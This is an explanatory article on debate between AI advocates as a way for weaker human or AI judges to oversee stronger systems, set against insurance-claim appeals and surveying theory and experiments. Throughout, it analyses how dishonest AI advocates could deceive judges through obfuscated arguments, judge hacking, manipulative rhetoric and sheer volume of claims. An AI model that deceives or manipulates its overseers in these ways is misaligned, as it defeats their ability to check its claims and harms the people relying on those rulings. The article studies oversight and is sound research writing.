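The challenger also needs roughly the same knowledge as the defender. Two copies of the same model nearly meet this condition, especially if the challenger can see the defender's reasoning. A defender built on a stronger or very different model could hide flaws in its argument from the challenger.

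Readers disagreed about how much this result achieves. One published comment praised the mathematics but argued that the result should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. A reply suggested that it should change most people's views, because obfuscated arguments now seemed to threaten only completeness. The commenter answered that the problem had always been about completeness, since a judge could stop liars by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the hard part was not ignoring honest arguments too. The commenter also doubted that the new rules handled the examples that had first revealed the problem.

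The commenter's point matters more for appeals, because an adjudicator who rules against every unstable argument will overturn correct refusals that depend on one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in its research agenda *Cognitive Science* that nobody has tested prover-estimator debate empirically, and proposes trying it with human participants. AISI also wants experiments on how small changes in the inputs affect such debates, because it may not be possible to prove that the debates are stable.

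### Penalising fragile arguments

The rules that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 cover the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, but the challenger doesn't have to estimate any probabilities. Each round has three steps:

1. The defender splits its claim into sub-claims and states which of them are true. A simple rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as a majority vote, must lead from these answers to the defender's claim.
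2. The challenger checks whether too few errors among the sub-claims would be enough to overturn the conclusion. If so, the defender loses at once.
3. Otherwise, the challenger draws one sub-claim at random, and the next round is about that sub-claim.

After the last round, the adjudicator rules on the claim that remains. The defender loses if her answer differs from its own.

Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that requires support from a majority of studies. A defender who reports that two thirds of the studies support it can go on to the third step, where a random draw has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a lie. A defender who reports 50 out of 99 loses at the second step without any check, even if the report is true.

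Most arguments mix different kinds of evidence, so Li and colleagues need a general measure of sensitivity. They give each sub-claim a weight so that any set of sub-claims whose errors would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is the argument's fractional block sensitivity, ρ.

Suppose the refusal stands only if the patient took the earlier drug properly and most of 90 studies point the same way. The defender says 60 of them do. An error about the drug would overturn the refusal by itself, so that sub-claim needs a weight of 1. Overturning the majority takes 15 errors, so each of the 60 studies needs a weight of 1/15, and these weights add up to 4. Adding the weight for the drug sub-claim gives ρ = 5.

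The challenger draws sub-claims in proportion to their weights, so it picks the drug one time in five and one of the studies the other four times. If the conclusion is false, the false sub-claims together weigh at least 1, so each draw has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one, here 20%. The challenger can work this out from the structure of the argument without knowing which sub-claims are false.

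The insurer would set a limit on ρ and a number of rounds, d. One run of the debate then catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. With a one-in-four chance at each of three levels, that is 1 in 64. The advocates can repeat the process with new draws:

chance of at least one catch in 292 runs = 1 − (63/64)²⁹² ≈ 99%

If each round splits a claim into 99 sub-claims, checking everything would mean ruling on some 970,000 end points instead of 292.

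Random draws save work only when the evidence overlaps. If an argument is a chain of 99 steps that all have to hold, ρ is 99, and random draws take at least as much work as checking every step. Limiting ρ is not enough by itself. The obfuscated argument about old damage splits each claim into only two, so ρ is 2 in every round, and the argument would pass a limit of 4. But after ten rounds, one run has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the flaw, and it would take about 4,700 runs to find it with 99% probability. The insurer therefore has to limit the number of rounds too, which leaves an honest defender only a few rounds to get from the refusal down to claims that a layperson can judge.

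The 2026 rules give a stronger guarantee than the 2025 rules for prover-estimator debate. Under the 2025 rules, every dishonest strategy has a winning reply, but that reply depends on the strategy, possibly in complicated ways, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions. Under the 2026 rules, honesty is each advocate's best strategy on every question, whatever the other advocate does. An average guarantee may be good enough for training a system, but it doesn't help a patient whose appeal is one of the exceptions.

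### How few rulings could be enough

Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules could do much better. They imagine a checker who sees the entire argument, has an honest challenger to help her, and can question the defender as much as she likes. Suppose every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the checker must reach the right verdict with a probability of at least 1 − ε, whether the claim is true or false. She then needs at least this many human rulings:

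(1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

For a ρ of 4, three rounds and 99% accuracy, that is about 63. Better rules could therefore reduce the 292 rulings, but not below 63, because wherever she chooses to look, some set of errors that would change the verdict lies mostly elsewhere. The proof treats human judgement as a black box. Mathematicians can sometimes do better by opening the box, but Li and colleagues think that for human judgement this would amount to reading the code that produces it, which seems implausible.

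Another result from 2026 appears to contradict this one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how many bits of a debate a judge has to inspect, a number that they call debate query complexity. In their main method, one advocate writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and the other writes down the position of a step that doesn't follow. The judge reads that position, then the result of the step and the two earlier values that it depends on. For a calculation with m steps, the judge inspects:

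log₂ m + 3 bits

That is 23 bits for about a million steps, and doubling the length of the calculation adds only one more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of bits grows logarithmically like this for every problem that debate can settle efficiently. They give a figure of around 20 bits for a question a million bits long, but that is the minimum when every bit of the question matters. If checking the debate takes as many steps as the square of the question's length, their formula gives about 43 bits.

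The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the challenger. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume advocates with unlimited computing power, so the challenger always knows which step is false. Li and colleagues allow for a challenger that has to search for the false step. Of the 292 rulings, 291 go into finding the flaw and one into judging it. At one minute each, they would take almost five hours, longer than the adjudicator's afternoon.

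### When the adjudicator gets a small claim wrong

All these results assume that people rule correctly on the smallest claims, because the theory defines the correct answer as whatever follows from those rulings. If ruling on every one of these claims would lead the adjudicator to the wrong conclusion, a debate that works perfectly will take her less effort but lead her to the same conclusion.

Suppose the judge gets 5% of small claims wrong at random, and a defender presents a sound argument for a correct refusal. If she checks 292 of these claims, she will find about 15 flaws that don't exist. If one flaw is enough to lose, the defender has less than one chance in three million of winning. For a sound argument to have a 95% chance of winning, she could misjudge no more than about one claim in 5,700.

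The adjudicator could count the flaws instead of acting on the first one. But a lying defender may encounter a real flaw in only 1 of every 64 runs, which raises the expected count from about 15 to about 19, and chance alone typically moves either count by about four. Telling an honest defender from a lying one with 99% reliability would take about 5,900 runs. She would also have to know her own error rate, because an honest defender before an adjudicator who errs 6.4% of the time is indistinguishable from this lying one before an adjudicator who errs 5% of the time.

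Rechecking only the alleged flaws takes much less work. Suppose a flaw counts only if two more people, ruling separately, also find it. If each person errs independently 5% of the time, the honest defender loses about 4% of the time and the liar about 98% of the time. When the defender is honest, rechecking adds only about 15 rulings.

Rechecking doesn't help if everyone makes the same mistake. The theory assumes that the advocates can predict human rulings, so an honest defender could try to avoid claims that people tend to misjudge. If it expects the adjudicator to misread five of its 60 supportive studies, it can rely on the other 55. But ten errors, rather than 15, would then be enough to overturn the majority, which raises ρ for the studies from 4 to 5.5. If the limit on ρ is 4, the defender would lose even though the studies support its claim.

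### Steering towards the adjudicator's mistakes

A dishonest advocate can also win by predicting and exploiting the adjudicator's mistakes, which researchers call judge hacking. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), a study with 369 participants, found that manipulative rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

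Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) study judge hacking in theory. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), they show that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. They also argue that a judge's average accuracy matters less than her accuracy on the worst claims an adversary can present.

Her worst-case accuracy is especially far below her average accuracy under rules that split claims into smaller ones, because the advocates influence which small claims she sees. Suppose she judges 95% of small claims correctly, and all her errors concern blood tests where a low result is a bad sign, because she assumes every low result is good. A lying defender can build its argument so that all its false small claims concern such tests, and she will then accept every false claim she checks. Running more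 checks doesn't help, because she makes the same mistake each time.

A dishonest challenger can also exploit her errors. If she errs on 5% of the 970,299 end points in a sound argument, she would reject about 48,500 true claims, and the challenger needs to lead her to only one of them. Li and colleagues' rules require the challenger to draw sub-claims at random, but a dishonest challenger could just pretend to. The insurer should therefore run the draw itself, which would bring the number of true claims she rejects back down to about 15 in 292 checks.

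In prover-estimator debate, the defender writes the sub-claims, which creates a further risk. If people rate claims as less probable when the wording sounds negative, the defender may be able to word the sub-claims so that the human ratings contradict one another. The challenger's ratings must be consistent, so it would lose points either for contradicting itself or for disagreeing with the human.

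Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that juries could reduce judge hacking, as Carro and colleagues report. The simplest argument for a jury is that independent errors tend to cancel. If each juror errs 5% of the time, the majority of a three-member jury is wrong about 0.7% of the time, and the majority of a seven-member jury about 0.02%. In 292 checks of a sound argument, juries of three would wrongly find about two flaws, and juries of seven would most likely find none.

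But a claim that misleads most people will also mislead most juries. If 60% of potential jurors would misjudge a claim, a single juror gets it wrong 60% of the time and a jury of seven gets it wrong 71% of the time. A dishonest advocate would look for such claims. Voudouris, Witte and Akata predict that larger juries won't help when the jurors share a bias, and they see more promise in diverse juries. For the insurer, a diverse jury would need members who misread medical evidence in different ways, which is harder to arrange than a mix of ages or occupations.

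They leave open how diverse a jury must be, whether jurors should deliberate, whether confident jurors should count for more, and whether AI systems should serve alongside humans. AISI's agenda includes several of the same questions.

Juries would also multiply the work, since seven jurors on each of 292 checks would make 2,044 rulings for one patient. The insurer could avoid most of these rulings by calling a jury only when the first adjudicator finds a flaw, but that would protect only honest defenders. A dishonest defender could exploit the first adjudicator's bias so that she finds no flaw, and the jury would then never see the claim.

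## Experiments with human adjudicators

Theories of debate assume that people rule correctly on the small claims at the end of an argument. Experiments can instead test how often a person picks the right side after hearing two advocates argue about a question with a known answer.

In these experiments, a judge usually chooses between two answers, one of which is right, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for one answer unopposed. They assign the consultant the wrong answer about half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant also scores about 50%.

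### Questions about a story the judge has not read

In the first experiments, Parrish and colleagues (2022) tested debates of one or two turns on hard reading-comprehension questions. Carro and colleagues report that these debates did not make judges more accurate.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested longer debates between skilled human debaters. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. She scored 0 if she ended certain of the right answer and −1 if she stayed at even odds, and each extra round lowered her score by 0.05. Like the insurer's adjudicator, who has one afternoon, she therefore had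 a reason to keep the debate short.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. However, the judges were not typical laypeople, since the same 19 people served as both debaters and judges, and 12 of them belonged to New York University's debate team.

In 46% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In consultancies, 52% of the errors occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues therefore expect more skilled debaters to make debate more accurate and consultancy less so. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, accuracy was the same in both conditions. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving, or that their instructions did not bring out its best performance.

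In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did find a clear gain with AI debaters on questions of this kind. For each argument, GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen versions and a model picked the most persuasive. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. In an earlier test, people who could read the stories got 89% of such hard questions right, though Khan and colleagues think readers would do better on the questions chosen for their study.

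Judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript. As in the debates between people, wrong verdicts most often resulted from a weak case for the right answer, usually because the debater chose poor quotations. The equivalent in an appeal would be a challenger that never mentions the letter on page 412.

Some of the gain came just from the judges learning what was in the story. Khan and colleagues also point out that their method needs verified quotations, because otherwise the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story and the judge could not tell. The insurer's adjudicator would have this protection, since she can open the file. But the judges in the experiment could have answered the questions by reading the story, whereas reading the whole file would not be enough for her.

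### Claims on which people already have opinions

An adjudicator may well have views about insurers or expensive drugs before hearing the debate, whereas nobody has strong views about an obscure science-fiction story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 to test whether debate works on judges with strong opinions.

The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. They assessed claims from a collection that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical masks at blocking bacterial and viral aerosols. People who believe in masks can wrongly reject this claim because it sounds like an argument against masks. GPT-4o argued for and against each claim over three rounds, citing sources, and judges could ask questions. The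 judges gave an answer before the debate and another after it.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly after consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream judges and sceptics each gained about seven points from debate. With a lone consultant, mainstream judges fell from 63% to 56%, while sceptics rose from 59% to 64%. The paper's summary reports improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but these figures compare debate with consultancy, not with judges' initial accuracy, and the difference among sceptics is small enough to be due to chance.

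Debate also gave judges a better idea of how much they knew than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the truth, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Answering "50% sure" every time would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies.

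### A stronger debater and less familiar topics

Carro and colleagues used a much more capable debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and ran five experiments with a total of 507 participants. They wrote pairs of statements about ten technologies and discoveries that most people know little about. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the government supported research into such flights and then concluded that they were not viable.

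Each participant first answered a general question, such as whether anyone has ever built a supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues kept roughly equal numbers of people who answered correctly and incorrectly, dropping some at random where necessary. The participant then chose between the two narrower statements, read a debate with three turns of about 100 words on each side, and chose again.

Of the 92 people who answered a question before and after reading a debate, 38 were right before (41.3%) and 53 after (57.6%). Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people who talked to a consultant, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

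The gain from debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% accuracy is poor for anyone who has to make decisions. A group of 92 people tossing coins would do at least this well about 9% of the time. The people in the debate condition also started about seven points below the average for the study's human judges, and some of those who had guessed wrong would have guessed right the second time without help. Groups of this size could easily produce the final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy by chance.

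Most of the improvement came from people who started with the wrong general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so more than half of them still chose the false statement after reading both sides. Among people who started with the right general belief, accuracy rose from 62% to 70%.

In another experiment, 89 people read a debate on one point and then answered a question about a different point within the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is also too close to 50% to rule out chance. This result matters less for appeals than it would for teaching, because an adjudicator only has to rule on the dispute she has heard.

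### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. In their analysis, they sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members never met, and took each group's majority answer as its verdict. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident members raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

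Most of that rise comes from the debate rather than the voting. In the three experiments that supplied the votes, individuals were right about 59% of the time after reading the debate. If three such people make independent errors, their majority is right about 63% of the time, almost exactly the accuracy observed.

Voting helped only the groups that were already likely to be right. When most members of a group had started with the right general belief, the majority was right 83% of the time after the debate, compared with about 70% for individuals with that belief. When most had started with the wrong one, the majority was right 42% of the time, compared with 44% for individuals. This fits what Voudouris, Witte and Akata predicted for jurors who share a bias. Replacing one adjudicator with three would therefore help a patient whose case most laypeople understand correctly after the debate,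 and slightly harm one whose case most of them misunderstand.

Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy. In one experiment, 127 people read a debate, answered, and then talked it over in small online groups for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it, because six people moved to the right answer and seven moved away from it. Another 105 people each held their discussion with two AI models, which argued for opposite statements. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. A jury that meets for days might do better than strangers typing for a few minutes, but an insurer could hardly afford such a jury for every appeal.

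### What the accuracy figures measure

The four main studies differ in what the debaters had that the judges lacked:

| Study | The debaters' advantage | Before or without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Access to the story | Close to guessing | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Access to the story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Scientific sources and general knowledge | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
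| Carro and colleagues | General knowledge | 51% (consultancy), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

Judges did best when the debaters could show them genuine quotations from a text that settled the question. The quotations plausibly helped because they gave judges something to rely on besides the debaters' word, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove this.

All four studies also make the judge's first guess nearly useless, because the truth is equally likely to be on either side. Carro and colleagues chose their participants so that about half would start with a false belief. Almost any useful information will improve on such a guess. The insurer's adjudicator can be right much more often without a debate, by upholding every refusal.

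A consultant who is wrong half the time also makes debate look better. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case, and it is a fair test of what a dishonest adviser can do, but the system in an appeal is wrong much less often. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges ended up right in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and in 37% when it was wrong. If the consultant had been right 90% of the time and the judges had reacted the same way, they would have been right 79% of the time overall. That is better than the 70% they reached with debate, but worse than the 90% they would have reached by always accepting the consultant's answer.

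Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) came closer to this situation in *Confirmation Bias* by studying people who check a model they know is usually right. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation from Lojban, an invented language. They could talk to GPT-3.5, which got 75% of the questions right by itself. People who used it got 69% right. People who also read a one-turn debate, with an argument for each answer, got 73% right, not significantly different from the model alone.

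The people in this experiment would have done at least as well by accepting all of the model's answers. That is only weak evidence against using debate in appeals, because the model was old and one turn leaves no room for a reply. Recchia and colleagues say their results reveal little about more elaborate methods. In their main experiment, which did not use debate, people had time to research the answers online. This research tended to make them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

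None of these studies tested debate on questions that need a long chain of reasoning. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, but they were not necessarily better at reasoning about it. Claude Opus 4.5 knew far more than the people it addressed, but Carro and colleagues describe their questions as "structurally simple", because someone who knows the facts can answer them without further reasoning. The questions on law and surgery in Recchia and colleagues' experiment needed real expertise, but the debates on them lasted only one turn.

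This limitation matters because an obfuscated argument needs many steps, and it is hard to build one about a single fact, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights. The experiments therefore give the strongest support for using debate in disputes over single facts, such as whether the patient took half the usual dose. They provide little evidence that debate would help decide whether forty entries in the file add up to a poor prognosis.

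### Two persuasive advocates

An AI system might also be so persuasive that people believe it whether or not it is right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 listeners. In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again.

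The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. They moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than that. Among listeners who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the groups of human persuaders.

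The effect extended to donations in the fourth experiment, where people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 21 pence. The changes in opinion mostly faded within ten months, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading would not help a patient, because the adjudicator rules straight after hearing the argument.

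The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. They wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI systems to roughly human message length and reply speed. Under these limits, the number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI systems did no better than debaters who had trained against them.

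The truth of those claims mattered little, which is more worrying for appeals. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equally large changes of opinion. When more of their partner's claims were false, listeners were hardly any more likely to feel that it had lied or made things up. An adjudicator who hears only one AI system therefore can't count on noticing that it is wrong.

Debate is supposed to solve this by having an opponent point out the false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues had only one persuader in each conversation, so their results can't show whether an equally persuasive opponent would cancel the effect. The COVID-19 experiment offers some evidence, because it used the same model alone and against an opponent. The figures that Rahman and colleagues give for judges with mainstream views allow a direct comparison:

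| | Lone consultant arguing against the judge's first answer | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who started right and switched to the wrong answer | 60% | 13% |
| Judges who started wrong and switched to the right answer | 78% | 43% |

Adding an opponent reduced harmful switches by more than three quarters and helpful ones by less than half. If the two sides' persuasion cancelled out regardless of the truth, the two percentages for debate should be about the same. Part of the gap may instead be because people who start with the right answer have better reasons for it and are therefore harder to persuade.

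GPT-4o is less capable than the newest models Hackenburg and colleagues tested, but the same pattern appears with a stronger debater. Claude Opus 4.5 was released between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6, both of which they tested. When it argued both sides in Carro and colleagues' study, 11% of the people who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one, and 35% of those who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one. So a second advocate still protects people to some extent when both advocates are strong persuaders.

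There is also some evidence that more persuasive debaters help judges find the right answer. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants arguing alone became more persuasive. However, developers had already trained these models to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

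Even if both advocates are equally skilled, an honest challenger could lose a good case to a defender willing to use the kind of manipulative rhetoric that Liu and colleagues tested.

An insurer can at least limit the length of arguments so that advocates can't win by making more claims than the adjudicator can check. Khan and colleagues limited debaters to 150 words per argument, and Carro and colleagues to about 100 words per turn, while Hackenburg and colleagues' AI systems averaged 294 words. Without a limit, two advocates could each make 37 factual claims, leaving the adjudicator with 74 and no time to check most. The drawback is that 100 words are probably too few to explain to a layperson why six published studies do or don't apply to this patient, though they are enough to point to a half dose on page 655.

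## Experiments with AI judges weaker than the advocates

The human experiments give little evidence about advocates who reason much better than their judge, or about advocates trained to win. Researchers have mostly studied both by replacing the human judge with an AI model weaker than the advocates. This lets them choose how much weaker the judge is and run far more debates. For each question in Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026), a model wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals of each critique, or about 52,500 texts in total. Judging them cost about $3.

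AI judges may also hear real appeals. An insurer could let one rule on every appeal and send only the doubtful cases to the adjudicator. An AI judge is an imperfect stand-in for her, though. It has usually been trained on much the same text as the advocates, so it may follow their arguments more easily than a layperson would and share more of their mistakes. But debate can also help an AI judge less than it helps a person. Carro and colleagues found that debate corrected people's judgements but not those of weaker AI models.

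### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Khan and colleagues' debaters had read a story that their judges had not. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) also hid the stories from their AI judge, and found that it ruled more accurately after they had trained the debaters to win.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) then gave the debaters and a weaker AI judge the same problems in mathematics, coding and logic, so the judge lacked only ability, not information. According to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate had little or no advantage over consultancy on such tasks. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, add that debate could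 do worse than letting the judge answer without help.

The insurer's adjudicator has both kinds of difficulty. She has no time to find the letter on page 412, and even if she read all forty entries on the patient's prognosis, she might not understand what they mean together.

### A critic that knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which debate helps a judge who can see everything. In their experiments, a strong model solves a problem and argues for its answer. The same model then acts as a critic and either agrees or disagrees with the answer, and a weaker model decides whether the answer is right. In the comparison condition, the strong model argues for its answer with no critic. This is a fairer form of consultancy than the usual one, because the consultant never has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong.

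The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. A computer could check every answer, so the researchers knew when the judge was mistaken.

They did not use accuracy as their main measure, because it can reward a judge for accepting everything. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 61% of the puzzles, so a judge that always agreed with it would be right 61% of the time without catching a single error. Their measure, macro-F1, is the average of two scores. The score for wrong answers is:

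2 × wrong answers the judge rejects ÷ (all answers it rejects + all answers that are wrong)

The score for right answers is calculated the same way, but with acceptance in place of rejection. A judge that always agreed with Opus 4.6 would get a macro-F1 of only 0.378 out of 1.

*When does debate help a weak judge* added mathematics problems in June 2026. The scores for all eight combinations are below. "Answer alone" means the judge read the answer without any further argument for or against it.

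| Task, with strong model / judge | Answer alone | Lone advocate | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
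| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat the lone advocate by 14 to 16 points in three of the original five pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen models on programming fell to 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. With mathematics included, Elasky and colleagues count a benefit in five of eight pairings.

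For an appeal, it is more useful to compare debate with the answer alone, since a judge could always just read the decision and its reasons. Full debate beats the answer alone by more than a point in only four pairings. On the mathematics problems with the gpt-oss models, the lone advocate lowered the judge's score from 0.750 to 0.682, and debate only brought it back to 0.746.

In the original study, debate helped only where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was at most 0.7 points better. Every model was better at checking answers than at producing them, but that was not enough to make debate useful.

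The judge also had to check the critic's objection, not just report it. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts of correct rulings to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. Where debate helped, judges had done this in over 90% of correct rulings in full debates. The gpt-oss judge had done it in 82% of its correct rulings with a lone advocate but only 31% in full debates. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so we can't tell from this experiment which matters more.

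Debate helped mostly by getting judges to reject wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points with debate, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same. The equivalent in an appeal would be catching more wrong decisions without overturning more correct ones.

How much this would help depends on how many decisions are wrong. If 5 refusals in 100 are wrong, reducing the share of errors missed by ten percentage points corrects one more refusal in every 200 appeals. Wrongly overturning an extra 0.6% of the correct refusals would more than cancel that gain, and an experiment with 120 puzzles is too small to rule out such an increase.

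Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message. In the pairings that benefited, judges who read only that message reached the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. That result may not justify an insurer giving the adjudicator one written objection and skipping the replies. A critic of a computer program can name an input on which the program fails, which leaves little to dispute, but in the patient's case the half dose looked decisive until the defender mentioned her kidneys.

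### Checking the critic or copying it

The judges may have done less checking than these results suggest. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall, roughly the share of answers it labelled correctly, was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder. But Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably just rubber-stamping the critic, although they had told it to verify the answer. The high rates of checking in their earlier review cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show how often judges checked a critic that misled them.

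Copying the critic worked fairly well in these experiments because the critic was free to agree. A judge who copied an assigned challenger would overturn every refusal. One commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments made the related complaint that this was a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate.

The commenter also worried that macro-F1 favours judges that accept and reject about equally often, whether or not they are right. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Debate still raised balanced accuracy by 5.8 to 14.3 points in the five successful pairings, and ordinary accuracy by 2.5 to 10.9 points.

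Another commenter pointed out that the critic and judge always came from the same family of models. A judge might understand a related critic's arguments unusually well, but the two might also overlook the same errors. Neither effect would apply to a human adjudicator.

### Letting the advisers settle it

If a judge is too weak to follow an argument between experts, the experts might do better to resolve it themselves. Jiang and colleagues tested this with two pairs of strong models and very difficult multiple-choice questions, many at graduate level. They kept 620 cases in which the two models in a pair disagreed and one was right.

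In the debates, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In the cooperative version, called disagreement resolution, the models looked for the premise or step on which their disagreement depended, and either could adopt the other's answer after each turn. Weak judges were right 57.0% of the time when they read the two models' separate arguments, with no exchange between them. Cooperation raised this to 62.1%, while debate lowered it to 49.2%.

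Cooperation helped largely by letting the models make the decision instead of the judge. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1% accuracy therefore mostly measures how often discussion leads two strong models to agree on the correct answer. Someone who knew which model in each pair was stronger and always chose its original answer would have been right 64.6% of the time.

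The benefit of cooperation also depended on the judge. With one pair of advisers, Jiang and colleagues compared judges at three levels of ability. The weakest judges did 6.3 points better with cooperation than with debate, while those at the two stronger levels did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. The stronger judges apparently learned something from hearing the two sides attack each other. A layperson judging medical arguments may well be closer to the weakest judges, which is a reason to take cooperation seriously.

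However, Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers reason honestly. A dishonest defender could talk the challenger out of a good objection, and the adjudicator would then see two capable systems agreeing that the refusal was right. She could not rely on the models' stated confidence to spot the problem, because they were usually highly confident when they settled on a wrong answer.

Even a method that works now may stop working as the advocates improve. *Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used Elo ratings, the measure of skill used in chess, to compare debate with three other games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate succeeded most often at a given gap in ratings, but every method succeeded less often as the stronger model improved. When an insurer upgrades its deciding system and its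 advocates, the gap widens because the adjudicator stays the same, so the insurer would have to test the appeal procedure again after each upgrade.

### The biases of an AI judge

AI judges have weaknesses unrelated to the difficulty of the question. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had eight AI judges choose between pairs of answers in a set designed to be misleading. Reversing the order of the answers changed 32% of the weakest judge's verdicts, and 12% to 15% of verdicts in the stronger of the two judge families compared. Meaningless padding also swayed the judges, with a measured bias of 55% for the weakest and about 13% for the stronger family.

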